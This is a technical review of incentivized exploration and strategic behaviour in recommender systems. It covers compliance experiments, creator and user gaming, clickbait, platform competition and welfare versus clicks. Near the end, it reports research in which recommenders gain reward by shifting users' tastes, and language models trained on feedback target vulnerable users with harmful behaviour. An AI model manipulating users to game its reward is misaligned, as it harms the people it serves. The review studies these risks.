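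Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Seeing a film in the survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while a recommendation raised it by 1.8, so recommendations did much more than remind people that a film existed. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. This supports the theory's premise that recommendations influence choices by changing beliefs.

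The experiment did not test whether people accept exploratory recommendations, because MovieLens recommended films it predicted the user would like and showed the rating it predicted for that user. MovieLens also had no commercial reason to mislead anyone.

Recommendations also raised the probability that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. They therefore prompted people to look for more information, whereas the basic theory assumes that the recommendation is all a user learns. If the details lower users' opinion of an unfamiliar film, they may refuse a recommendation that would otherwise have been worth following.

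A platform with a large catalogue must also expect most recommendations to produce no additional viewing. If each recommendation raises the chance of a viewing by 1.8 percentage points, the platform would need about 1,100 recommendations to get 20 additional viewings of a film. A film the algorithm does not rank highly would probably need more.

### Whether users can judge a recommender

Commitment requires users to know and believe the platform's policy, but in practice they may have to judge it from experience. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested this with 284 online participants, who chose from lists of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by the participant's own risk preferences. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform. Participants knew there were two algorithms, labelled 1 and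 2, but not how they worked.

Participants chose the top-ranked lottery 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% with the biased one. They could see each lottery's odds, so they could reject a poor recommendation without knowing anything about the algorithm. Even so, the biased algorithm lowered their expected winnings by about $0.70 per round.

After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could spend up to $1 to increase their chance of getting the one they preferred for the next ten rounds. On average they paid $0.14 for the aligned algorithm, but the amount was only weakly related to how much they stood to gain from using it.

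Users of an exploration scheme face a harder task, because they can't see the quality of the recommended option. They have to rely on their opinion of the whole policy, and Schleef's participants were poor at valuing policies even when shown the odds. A platform therefore can't assume that users will recognize a trustworthy policy from experience, and may need an outside auditor to confirm that it keeps its promises.

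### Language-model assistants as users

No experiment published so far, including in 2025 and 2026, seems to test whether language-model assistants follow recommendations in an incentivized exploration scheme. Measuring how well a language model explores a bandit problem on its own does not show whether it would follow recommendations, because the model then makes all the choices and collects all the rewards.

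An assistant might comply more reliably than a person because it can calculate what a recommendation implies. But if one assistant served nearly all diners and pooled their experiences, the platform would lose most of its information advantage. An experiment should therefore compare assistants that remember other users' results with assistants that don't. It should also vary their instructions, since an assistant told to consider everyone's welfare might accept a trial that one acting only for its user would refuse.

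### A protocol for testing a scheme

The three-diner scheme suits a direct test because its predictions are exact. Participants could take turns in sequences of ten, with new restaurants for each sequence, and be paid according to the quality of the restaurant they choose.

1. **Check comprehension.** After explaining the policy, ask participants what a recommendation of B implies about A's quality, and whether B may still be untried. Keep people who answer wrongly, and report results with and without them. Bao and colleagues replaced participants who failed their questions, so their results describe people who understood the task. A platform can't replace its users.
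2. **Include comparison groups.** Randomly assign sequences to recommendations only, full information or no information. The last group shows how often people would choose B anyway. Another group could see selected reviews, as in the design by Immorlica and colleagues, which requires less reasoning from users.
3. **Measure compliance by type of recommendation.** Record it separately for A, for B when an earlier diner has found it excellent, and for B as an experiment. Diners at the same place in the sequence should not be able to tell the two kinds of B recommendation apart. If they refuse experiments more often, they may have learned about past results from another source.
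4. **Vary the incentive.** Cutoffs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give diner 2 an expected gain of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 from following a recommendation of B. The platform can then set the margin according to how people actually respond.
5. **Measure welfare as well as compliance.** Compare average quality over the whole sequence, and report diner 2's average separately, because that diner gives up the most compared with full disclosure.

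If everyone behaves as the theory predicts, average quality over ten diners will be 0.649 with recommendations and 0.610 with full information. Random variation in the restaurants' quality can easily hide this difference. An experiment with separate draws for each condition would need about 970 sequences per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Using the same draws in every condition, as Hoelzemann and Klein did, reduces this to about 120 sequences, or 1,200 people, per condition. Refusals would make the difference smaller, so a pilot should measure compliance before the researchers choose a sample size.

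## Allowing for creators and users who adapt to the algorithm

All the schemes so far assume that a restaurant's quality stays the same whatever the platform recommends. But owners may change what they offer when an algorithm decides how many diners they get. Users may also change what they click on if they know that clicks shape their recommendations. The rewards a platform observes then depend on its own past choices, and its regret can be zero even when its users do badly.

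### Policy regret

Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the expected reward in round t when the learner has chosen arms a₁ to a_t, and let X₁, …, X_T be its actual choices. When rewards can change, theorists usually define regret as

max over a of Σ_t E[ r_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, a) − r_t(X₁, …, X_t) ]

This compares each choice with arm a in the same round, after the same history. If past choices affect rewards, the comparison describes an impossible situation, in which restaurants respond to the platform's actual recommendations while all the diners secretly eat at a. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which changes the history too:

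max over a of Σ_t E[ r_t(a, …, a) − r_t(X₁, …, X_t) ]

The two measures are equal if rewards don't depend on past choices. To see how much they can differ otherwise, suppose two counters in a food hall, A and B, share a kitchen that buys ingredients according to recent demand. Meals at both counters are good with probability 0.8 if the last two diners went to the same counter, and 0.5 if they went to different counters. The probability is 0.8 on the first two evenings.

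A platform that alternates between A and B for 1,000 evenings gets a rate of 0.5 from the third evening on. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the other counter was never better on the same evening. But if it had always chosen A, the rate would have stayed at 0.8. Its policy regret is therefore 998 × 0.3, or about 299 good meals, and grows linearly with the number of evenings.

The platform can avoid most of this loss by switching less often. With blocks of 20 evenings at each counter, only the second evening after each switch is bad, and policy regret falls to 49 × 0.3, or about 15. Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a general method called mini-batching. It repeats each choice for τ rounds and gives the bandit algorithm only the average result. If rewards depend on the last m choices and the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

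τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is larger because every mistake now lasts τ rounds. The second allows for m unrepresentative rounds after each switch, and the third covers an unfinished last block. When R(J) grows as √J, the best block length is about T^(1/3) and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, each block lasts 100 rounds and regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

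No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment can remember everything. Suppose sending the first diner to one of the two counters permanently ruins the kitchen. Every algorithm sends the first diner to one of the counters with probability at least 1/2, and that counter may be the harmful one. The algorithm's policy regret is then linear, although its ordinary regret is still zero.

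This worst case is too pessimistic for restaurant owners, who want visits or profits, not to harm the platform. A single fixed arm can also be a poor benchmark, because an owner guaranteed every visit has no reason to cook well. Researchers who study creators therefore specify what creators want and look for an algorithm that rewards good behaviour.

### Creators who keep part of the reward

In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), an arm the learner picks receives a reward v, chooses an amount x to pass on to the learner, and keeps v − x. If the arm is a restaurant, v could be the value of the best meal the owner could serve at the listed price, and x the value of the meal the diner gets.

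Suppose that v is always 1 at A and 0.8 at B, and that the platform uses EXP3, an algorithm with low ordinary regret on any sequence of rewards. If the owners compete, A serves meals worth slightly more than 0.8, wins almost all the diners and keeps about 0.2 per round. If both serve worthless meals, EXP3 receives the same reward from each and sends about half the diners to each. A then keeps about 0.5 per round and B about 0.4, so both are better off. The platform's regret is again zero, because neither restaurant ever offered anything better.

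Either owner could win more diners by serving slightly better food, so they need a way to enforce the arrangement. They can watch where the platform sends diners, and if it starts to favour one restaurant, the other owner retaliates by passing on their full rewards. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm with low regret on arbitrary reward sequences, there are some problems where the arms have an approximate equilibrium in which the learner's average reward tends to zero. With fixed values of v, this can happen whenever the gap between the best two arms is less than roughly one divided by the number of arms. The proof doesn't show that owners would find this equilibrium, and the paper leaves open whether the same algorithms also have better ones.

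Collusion is harder if owners can't see one another's results. *Robust and Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2023) assumes that each arm knows only its own history. A platform could make this true by keeping visitor numbers private, but owners would then have less information for planning.

Braverman and colleagues propose a mechanism similar to a second-price auction. The platform asks each arm for its mean reward and compensates it so that reporting truthfully is its best strategy. The platform then keeps choosing the arm with the highest mean, as long as that arm hands over a reward equal to the second-highest mean in every round. In the example, diners get meals worth 0.8 and A keeps 0.2. No mechanism can guarantee more than the second-highest mean, so the platform may have to give up the whole difference between the top two means.

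The mechanism does all its learning at the start, so it fails if the arms' reward distributions change later. It also sometimes requires an arm to pass on more than it received in that round. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025) remove this requirement in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*. Their mechanism has an equilibrium in which arms pass on as much as possible, and the learner still gets the second-highest mean. Regret against that benchmark is of order log T/Δ, or √(T log T) in the worst case.

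### Floods of contributions and duplicates

The number of arms can also depend on the algorithm. *Learning and incentives in user-generated content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2013) studies creators who want to be shown to viewers and decide whether to contribute and how much effort to put into quality. UCB1 tries every arm at least once, so even a worthless contribution gets some attention. Ghosh and Hummel find that the algorithm still attracts good contributions if there are few potential contributors compared with viewers, but attracts very poor ones if the number of potential contributors grows in proportion to the number of viewers.

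Suppose 1,000 owners could each open a food stall in a town with 1,000 diners. A throwaway stall costs half the profit from one visit. UCB1 tries every stall once, so all 1,000 owners open one, and these first trials use up every diner.

Ghosh and Hummel's remedy is to explore only a random sample of about √T contributions, here 32. Even if the algorithm sends ten diners to each sampled stall before dropping it, a throwaway stall would get only 0.32 visits on average, too few to cover its cost. A stall good enough to win the remaining 680 diners would average about 22. But 97% of stalls never get a visitor, including most of the good ones.

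Liu and Ho's *Incentivizing High Quality User Contributions* studies contributors who arrive one after another. Standard bandit algorithms again attract a flood of low-effort contributions, and regret is linear. Their algorithm, Rand_UCB, adds randomization to UCB so that a new contribution is not always explored.

A creator can also get more attention by submitting the same item several times. If creator A has one listing and creator B has nine identical ones, an algorithm that explores all listings equally gives B 90% of its trials. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) explores each creator's arms separately, which removes the advantage of duplicates. But a creator with nine different items then gets fewer trials per item than a creator with one, and the method requires the platform to know which accounts belong to the same person.

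Some manipulation needs no special remedy. The same paper cites work by Feng and co-authors showing that popular bandit algorithms are fairly robust to arms that inflate their own rewards, for example through fake reviews, if each arm has a fixed total budget for manipulation.

### Clickbait

A restaurant's owner also chooses the photographs and description that diners see before they visit. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, separate an arm's click rate s, which its owner chooses, from the mean reward μ after a click, which is fixed. The owner wants as many clicks as possible. The platform also wants the description to be accurate, so its utility might be

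u(s, μ) = s · μ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ is the weight it gives to accuracy. The platform's preferred click rate is s*(μ) = (1 + 1/(2λ)) · μ. With λ = 5 and a restaurant worth 0.8, this is 0.88 and gives the platform a utility of 0.672. If the owner exaggerates until everyone clicks, utility falls to 0.6.

Better estimates don't solve this problem. Suppose the platform already knows every restaurant's μ and s, and no restaurant other than the best is worth more than 0.7. The others can offer a utility of at most 0.51, so the best restaurant is still the platform's best choice even when it exaggerates as much as possible. The platform therefore loses 0.072 in every round.

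Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-S, picks arms by their rewards as UCB1 does, but also keeps a confidence interval for each arm's click rate. If an arm's click rate is clearly too high or too low for any plausible value of its reward, the algorithm permanently excludes it from recommendation. The platform announces this rule in advance as a deterrent. An owner who chooses exactly s*(μ) avoids exclusion with probability at least 1 − 1/T².

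Owners can still exaggerate by less than the platform can detect. The best arms get many trials, so in equilibrium their click rates differ from s* by at most about √(K/T), ignoring logarithms. An arm that is worse by Δ gets fewer trials, so its owner can exaggerate in proportion to Δ, but the platform seldom recommends it. Regret is of order √(KT log T) in every equilibrium, and the minimum for any mechanism is of order √(KT), so dealing with clickbait increases the order of regret by at most a factor of √(log T).

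Detection can still take a long time. Suppose a restaurant is worth 0.7 and everyone clicks on it, although its click rate should be 0.77. With T = 50,000, UCB-S needs about 1,800 displays to detect the exaggeration. A platform with many small creators may never collect that much data on most of them.

In simulations, the owners of four arms with rewards between 0.675 and 0.75 adjusted their arms' click rates after every 50,000 rounds. With ordinary UCB, all four click rates stayed close to 1. With UCB-S, the best arm's click rate settled near the desired rate, and the owners of worse arms exaggerated more. At first, regret was higher with UCB-S than with UCB, because UCB-S excluded dishonest arms and chose at random when none were left. A platform that introduces such a rule should therefore expect higher regret during the transition. The theory assumes that owners choose their descriptions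 once, and it is an open question whether the threat of exclusion works if they can keep changing them.

### Creators' effort and the speed of learning

A video maker who uploads every week decides how much effort to put into each video. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues show in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that standard algorithms can make this effort disappear. In their model, a producer earns 1 for each recommendation and pays p^c to make content of quality p, where c is at least 1. The producer values income in the next round at β times the same income now.

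The platform uses LinHedge or LinEXP3, versions of standard algorithms that allow for differences between users. Their learning rate η determines how much one result changes later recommendations. With LinHedge, raising quality from 0 to p increases the probability of each later recommendation by at most ηp. Over a long future, this is worth at most ηp · β/(1 − β). Since the producer won't pay more than that, p^c can't exceed it, and

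p ≤ ( η · β/(1 − β) )^(1/(c−1))

Learning rates usually fall as 1/√t to keep regret low. With β = 0.9 and c = 2, the limit on quality is then 9/√t, which is 0.9 in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000. Producers lose their reason to make an effort because the algorithm reacts less and less to each result.

The obvious remedy is a higher learning rate, but then the game between producers may not have a simple equilibrium. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues instead set a minimum quality q and permanently stop recommending any producer who falls below it. With P equal producers, each gets 1/P of the recommendations. A producer who makes no effort in one round saves q^c but loses all later profits, so meeting the standard is worthwhile if

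q^c ≤ (β/(1 − β)) · (1/P − q^c)

which simplifies to q^c ≤ β/P. With ten producers, β = 0.9 and c = 2, the highest workable standard is 0.3, and it doesn't fall over time. If the platform sets it higher, producers prefer to save the effort and accept exclusion. The platform therefore has to know roughly what quality costs producers and how much they value future income. It also has to observe every producer's content in every round, and extending the method to ordinary bandit feedback is an open problem.

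When there are more producers, each has a smaller audience and can sustain only lower quality. A second algorithm therefore lets producers specialize in different groups of users. If all users have the same tastes, it can give the entire audience to one producer, who can then sustain a quality of √0.9, or about 0.95. The other nine producers lose their audience, and the platform depends on a single producer.

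These results conflict with the advice to switch slowly. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues note that delaying the use of feedback fails to encourage effort in their model, although earlier work proposed it to discourage gaming. Mini-batching also delays the use of feedback. It suits a platform whose main problem is that results are unrepresentative just after a switch, but it may be harmful if creators are deciding how hard to work.

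### Users who train their feeds

Users who decline to explore still reveal what they like through their choices. But some users choose content to change their later recommendations, according to a large online survey in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023). In the paper's model, the platform commits to a recommendation policy and shows new users some initial content. Users know that what they consume at this stage will affect their later recommendations, and the platform sees only a noisy signal of their tastes.

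Suppose a film service offers a new user a blockbuster, which they would enjoy at 0.9, and a documentary, which they would enjoy at 0.7. After the blockbuster, the service would recommend ten mainstream films worth 0.5 each to the user, and after the documentary, ten more documentaries worth 0.7 each. A user who anticipates this does better by choosing the documentary, which gives up 0.2 now to gain 2 later. The service then wrongly concludes that the user doesn't like blockbusters. Users who behave like this exaggerate how much they differ from others, and this particularly affects minorities.

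A seminar abstract from the Linde Institute at Caltech lists three changes that improve recommendations in this model, both on average and for minority groups:

- The platform can rely partly on prior knowledge of people's preferences. Users then have less reason to send signals, but those with unusual tastes may get worse recommendations.
- It can tell users that it won't base recommendations on content that almost everyone likes. The user in the example can then watch the blockbuster safely. The platform gives up some data, and users have to believe the promise.
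- It can start with content that is somewhat personalized but that the user will probably like. This makes honest choices more attractive, but safe choices may reveal less about individual tastes.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for such behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

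Participants told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations raised the number of ratings by 3.6, skips within five seconds by 3.0 and other clicks on the player by 6.9. Participants with this expectation also listened to each song for less time, so they apparently gave up some immediate enjoyment to teach the algorithm more.

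The participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but this can't easily explain all the results. Those told only about listening time gave fewer ratings than those given no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. The effect of expecting recommendations is also hard to explain this way, because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose. However, real platforms rarely tell users what their algorithms track, so the effect may be smaller there.

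In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. Some said they clicked "like" on songs they disliked to get more of the same genre, or used private browsing to keep a search out of their profile. The 47% is rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them.

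Strategic behaviour by users can help both them and the platform, as in an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) where users avoid clicking on a few comedy videos they enjoy because the platform would misread those clicks. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that such behaviour will be limited and mostly cooperative. It recommends letting users state their preferences directly and explaining recommendations, so that users have less reason to send indirect signals. But answering questions about their preferences takes users time, and some may answer strategically.

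Cooperative signals still cause problems when a platform changes its algorithm. As Cen and colleagues point out, a new algorithm may get more likes because users are trying to correct it. Past data may also be a poor guide to behaviour under the new algorithm, because users adapted their clicks to the old one.

Users can also act as a group. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) studies a recommender that explores little and whose users mostly have mainstream tastes. If everyone rates honestly, the majority get their favourite items, while the minority get popular items they don't like. The majority can help by giving high ratings to niche items the minority likes, and under certain conditions nobody's recommendations get worse. The platform could instead explore more for minority users itself, though some of the recommendations would be poor. If it filters out coordinated ratings as manipulation,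 it may remove the majority's help and leave the minority with items they don't like.

### Users' knowledge of their own tastes

A diner who always follows good recommendations for Thai restaurants may never find out whether they like Ethiopian food. In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo compare a user who chooses alone with one who always follows the recommender. Users can see some features of a product in advance, such as a film's genre, but discover others, such as a surprise ending, only afterwards. The recommender can infer both kinds from other people's ratings.

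A lone user therefore loses an average of g per choice even with perfect knowledge of their own tastes, because the best-looking film isn't always the best one. The recommender has to learn the user's tastes, but its total regret over T choices is at most

√( 2σ² · r · H · T )

where σ² is the variance of the noise in ratings, r is the number of underlying factors that describe tastes, and H measures the recommender's initial uncertainty about the user's best film. With the paper's values of σ = 0.5 and r = 40, a catalogue of 3,706 films and no initial information about the user, this is about 405 after 1,000 films. The recommender is then certain to be better if g exceeds about 0.4 rating points. Depending on it can be rational even if searching for films costs the user nothing.

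Rafieian and Zuo used MovieLens ratings to simulate users who follow a recommender and users who choose alone. They took 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's films as a test. The recommender soon chose better among these 20 than a simulated user who knew their own tastes from the start. But users who followed it learned their tastes more slowly. Rafieian and Zuo introduced a measure called counterfactual regret, the loss a user would suffer if the recommender were suddenly unavailable and they had to choose alone. It was consistently higher for users who had followed the recommender than for those who had always chosen alone.

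Ordinary regret doesn't measure how well users choose on their own, because it counts only the choices made with the recommender's help. The proposed remedy is to switch the recommender off at random. When it was unavailable 30% of the time, users chose about as well on their own as those who had never had a recommender, and their overall regret stayed close to that of fully dependent users.

These simulated users chose by Thompson sampling and learned only from films they watched. People who rate over 420 films are also far from typical. A real user might stop using a service that was unavailable on three evenings out of ten. An optional mode without recommendations would be less annoying, but the people who most need the practice might never use it.

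### Recognizing these responses in the data

A platform's logs show strategic behaviour only indirectly, and each pattern may have a non-strategic explanation. As Cen and colleagues' design suggests, a platform could test for strategic behaviour in users by changing what a random group believes about the algorithm while keeping the recommendations the same. Similar tests on creators are harder because creators compete for the same audience (see the section on measurement).

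| Response | What shows in the data | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Creators jointly hold back quality | Similar options get worse together and traffic is evenly split, while measured regret stays low | Costs have risen for everyone |
| Flood of poor contributions | Many new items get only their first few trials and then fail | The service has attracted more beginners |
| Duplicates | One creator has many nearly identical items | The items are real variants, such as branches of a restaurant |
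| Clickbait | A new title or picture raises clicks but lowers satisfaction after the click | The new title attracts a different audience |
| Falling effort | Established creators' new items get worse, but their share of recommendations hardly changes | Viewers have tired of a familiar style |
| Users training their feeds | Likes and skips change when only the description of the algorithm changes | The announcement reminded people that the buttons exist |
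| Users learning less about their tastes | Dependent users choose worse than similar users when the recommender is off | They are out of practice with the search tools |

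## Checking whether the platform itself wants to explore

The schemes described so far assume that the platform cares about its users' total long-term welfare. A platform that could lose users to a rival, or that earns money from clicks, may have other priorities. It may also announce an exploration policy and then break it.

### Competition for users

In *Competing Bandits*, Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) model two platforms that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and choose a platform, which then picks an arm for them. Only that platform sees the result, so a platform without users learns nothing. Each platform commits to an algorithm before the first user arrives and wants to attract as many users as possible. Users know both algorithms, the prior and their place in the order of arrival, but don't see past results.

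If every user goes to the platform with the higher expected reward, a rule called HardMax, neither platform explores. For example, two sites might recommend the restaurants from the three-diner scheme, where A has a prior mean of 0.5 and B is excellent with probability 0.4. One site publishes every review and the other uses the scheme. Diner 1 expects 0.5 from either site and picks one at random. Diner 2 doesn't know which site diner 1 picked, and expects 0.54 from the site with reviews and 0.50 from the other. Diner 2 therefore chooses the site with reviews, and so does everyone after that, because the other site gets no more data. Diners end up with an average reward of 0.628, although the scheme would have given them 0.700 from the fourth diner on.

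The BIC condition doesn't prevent this, because it compares a recommendation with what users could achieve on their own, not with what a rival offers them.

The general proof works the same way. An algorithm's expected reward is lower at the first step where it departs from greedy choice. Under HardMax, a platform that falls behind never gets the data to catch up. If users break ties fairly, the only equilibrium is for both platforms to choose greedily.

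Exploring can pay off if some users pick a platform at random, for instance because they know nothing about either one's reputation. The paper calls this rule HardMax&Random. Let L₁(n) and L₂(n) be the platforms' expected losses on their nth user, compared with the best arm, and let ε be the probability that a user picks the less attractive platform. Under mild conditions, platform 1 eventually wins all the users who don't choose at random if, for all large n,

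L₁(εn/2) < ½ · L₂(n)

Platform 1 must therefore have less than half its rival's loss even when it has seen far fewer users. Suppose that 10% of users choose at random, so ε is 0.05, and that platform 1's loss after n users is 1/√n. The condition holds after about 31,000 users if the rival is greedy and permanently loses 0.072 per user, and after about 4 million if the rival explores less efficiently, with a loss of 1/n^(1/3).

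Even then, a platform can beat a competitor that uses a good algorithm by copying that algorithm and replacing some of its choices with greedy ones. The copy learns more slowly but looks slightly better to each user. If two competing platforms can use any algorithm, there is typically no pair of algorithms that both would want to keep. They both choose the best algorithm if they are limited to a short list on which one is clearly best.

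Under a third rule, SoftMax, the probability of choosing a platform changes smoothly with the difference in expected reward. A platform with a better algorithm then wins under weaker conditions, but it typically attracts only slightly more than half of users.

Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Competing Bandits*, simulated users who know only each platform's reputation, defined as the average reward of its last 100 users. Each run had ten arms and 2,000 users, who always went to the platform with the better reputation. Both platforms began with a warm start. The table shows the share of users won by a platform that used Thompson sampling against a greedy rival:

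| Success rates of the ten arms | 20 initial users each | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good and very bad arms | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Evenly spread between 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One arm at 0.7, the others at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploration loses little reward in the last row because no arm is very bad. In the first row, with 20 initial users, exploration often ruined the platform's reputation before the platform could use what it had learned. On average, round 68 was the last in which a user chose a different platform from the previous user. In at least half of the runs, all 2,000 users chose the same platform. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", because a platform that loses users also loses the data it needs to improve.

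When 10% of users chose at random, Thompson sampling's share in this setting was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users it stayed near 30%.

A head start also makes exploration worthwhile. With the same kind of arms, a platform that had 200 extra users before a greedy rival entered won 88% of later users with Thompson sampling and 70% with greedy choice. The entrant did best by choosing greedily. When the first platform used Thompson sampling, the entrant won 12% with greedy choice and 0.3% with Thompson sampling. When Aridor and colleagues let the first platform keep only its early data, the greedy entrant won 15%, compared with 34% when the first platform kept only its reputation.

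Better algorithms are therefore most attractive at intermediate levels of competition, a pattern economists call an inverted U. The monopoly result assumes that users have nowhere else to go and that the monopolist picks the cheapest algorithm. A monopolist that cared about users' welfare would explore, and could serve them better than two platforms that each see only part of the data. Adding more greedy platforms did not help users in the simulations.

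The model leaves out prices, differences in taste and platforms that react to each other, and the simulations use no market data. Still, the results suggest asking how many users would leave after a few poor recommendations. An established service with loyal users can explore without losing many of them, while a newcomer may need to buy its first data or pay early users.

### Clicks and welfare

A platform without rivals may still learn about the wrong reward. Suppose a film service recommends one of two films to each of 1,000 visitors and measures success by clicks. Visitors who don't click gain nothing.

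| | Click rate | Average value after a click | Welfare per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Film B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Each recommendation of B adds 0.2 to the expected click regret, and each recommendation of A adds the same amount to the welfare regret, so the two add up to 200 over 1,000 recommendations. A good bandit algorithm that recommends B only 50 times has a click regret of 10 and a welfare regret of 190. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of 100 for each, so users would be better off with random recommendations than with a service that learns which option gets more clicks.

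Such a platform could even verify the BIC inequality in its own data if its staff used clicks as the reward, but the guarantee would not then cover how much users enjoy the films.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Impulsive reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments, so systems trained on clicks and viewing time tend to favour content that provokes such reactions. But the two goals often overlap. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors in which personalized rankings made consumers substantially better off than a uniform bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven. A platform therefore has to measure the gap on its own service, using outcomes that appear long after users click.

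### Systems that gain by changing their users

In the film example, tastes stay fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Training favours whatever raises the score, so the system can change its users without intending to.

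A learner that counts only the immediate reward should ignore this second route, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Short-sighted learners almost never cooperated at first, but they often did after the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Q-learning, another standard method, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without population-based training. Training a system to maximize only its immediate reward therefore does not reliably keep it from taking this route.

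The same paper simulates a news site where seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often if the top article interests them. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving learners between separate copies of the site so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender performs best in long trials may also be selecting for versions that change users' interests more.

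In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer. They scored the items users chose separately against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
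|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. Their later choices were worth nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a user model learned from past choices, which is all a real platform would have.

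These simulations show that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how common it is. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into their simulated news site. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes would increase the recommender's reward, and they acknowledge that random recommendations only roughly approximate having no recommender.

Changing someone's tastes isn't always harmful. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to such changes. For example, a listener might want to learn to like jazz. The paper proposes that recommenders learn which changes users want. Clicks alone wouldn't be enough for this, because a click doesn't show whether the user is happy with the taste behind it.

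Averages across users can also hide the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained on user feedback could learn to identify the small minority of users who rewarded harmful behaviour, and behave harmfully only with them.

A recent field experiment shows that a deployed recommender can have lasting effects on its users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, making users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. According to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), nearly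 5,000 people took part, and the effects persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. The researchers detected no effect on partisanship, and earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X experiment does not show that the algorithm had learned to change its users because doing so raised engagement.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to observing the learning process. A temporary campaign for a social purpose changed users' behaviour on a large platform, the recommender learned from this behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The recommender may have discovered interests that users already had, which is the purpose of exploration. Determining whether it discovered these interests or manipulated users would require evidence about what users wanted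 before the campaign.

### Reasons to keep a promised policy

Users must also believe the platform follows its announced rule. In the three-diner scheme, a platform that cares only about total welfare has little reason to cheat. If A's quality is 0.9, the rule sends diner 2 to A and diner 3 to B. Sending diner 2 to B instead would reveal B's quality one diner earlier, which is worth only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of a good meal.

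A platform that earns a commission from B gains every time it sends someone there. Let s be the probability, in diner 2's view, that the platform always recommends B. With a cutoff of 0.7, diner 2 follows a recommendation of B if

(1 − s) × 0.035 − s × 0.1 ≥ 0

The first number is B's expected advantage under the honest rule, counting only the cases in which the platform recommends B. The second is the difference between the prior means. Diner 2 therefore tolerates a suspicion of up to 26%. With a cutoff of 0.8, the first number is zero and Diner 2 refuses at any suspicion, so a platform that users don't fully trust should leave a margin.

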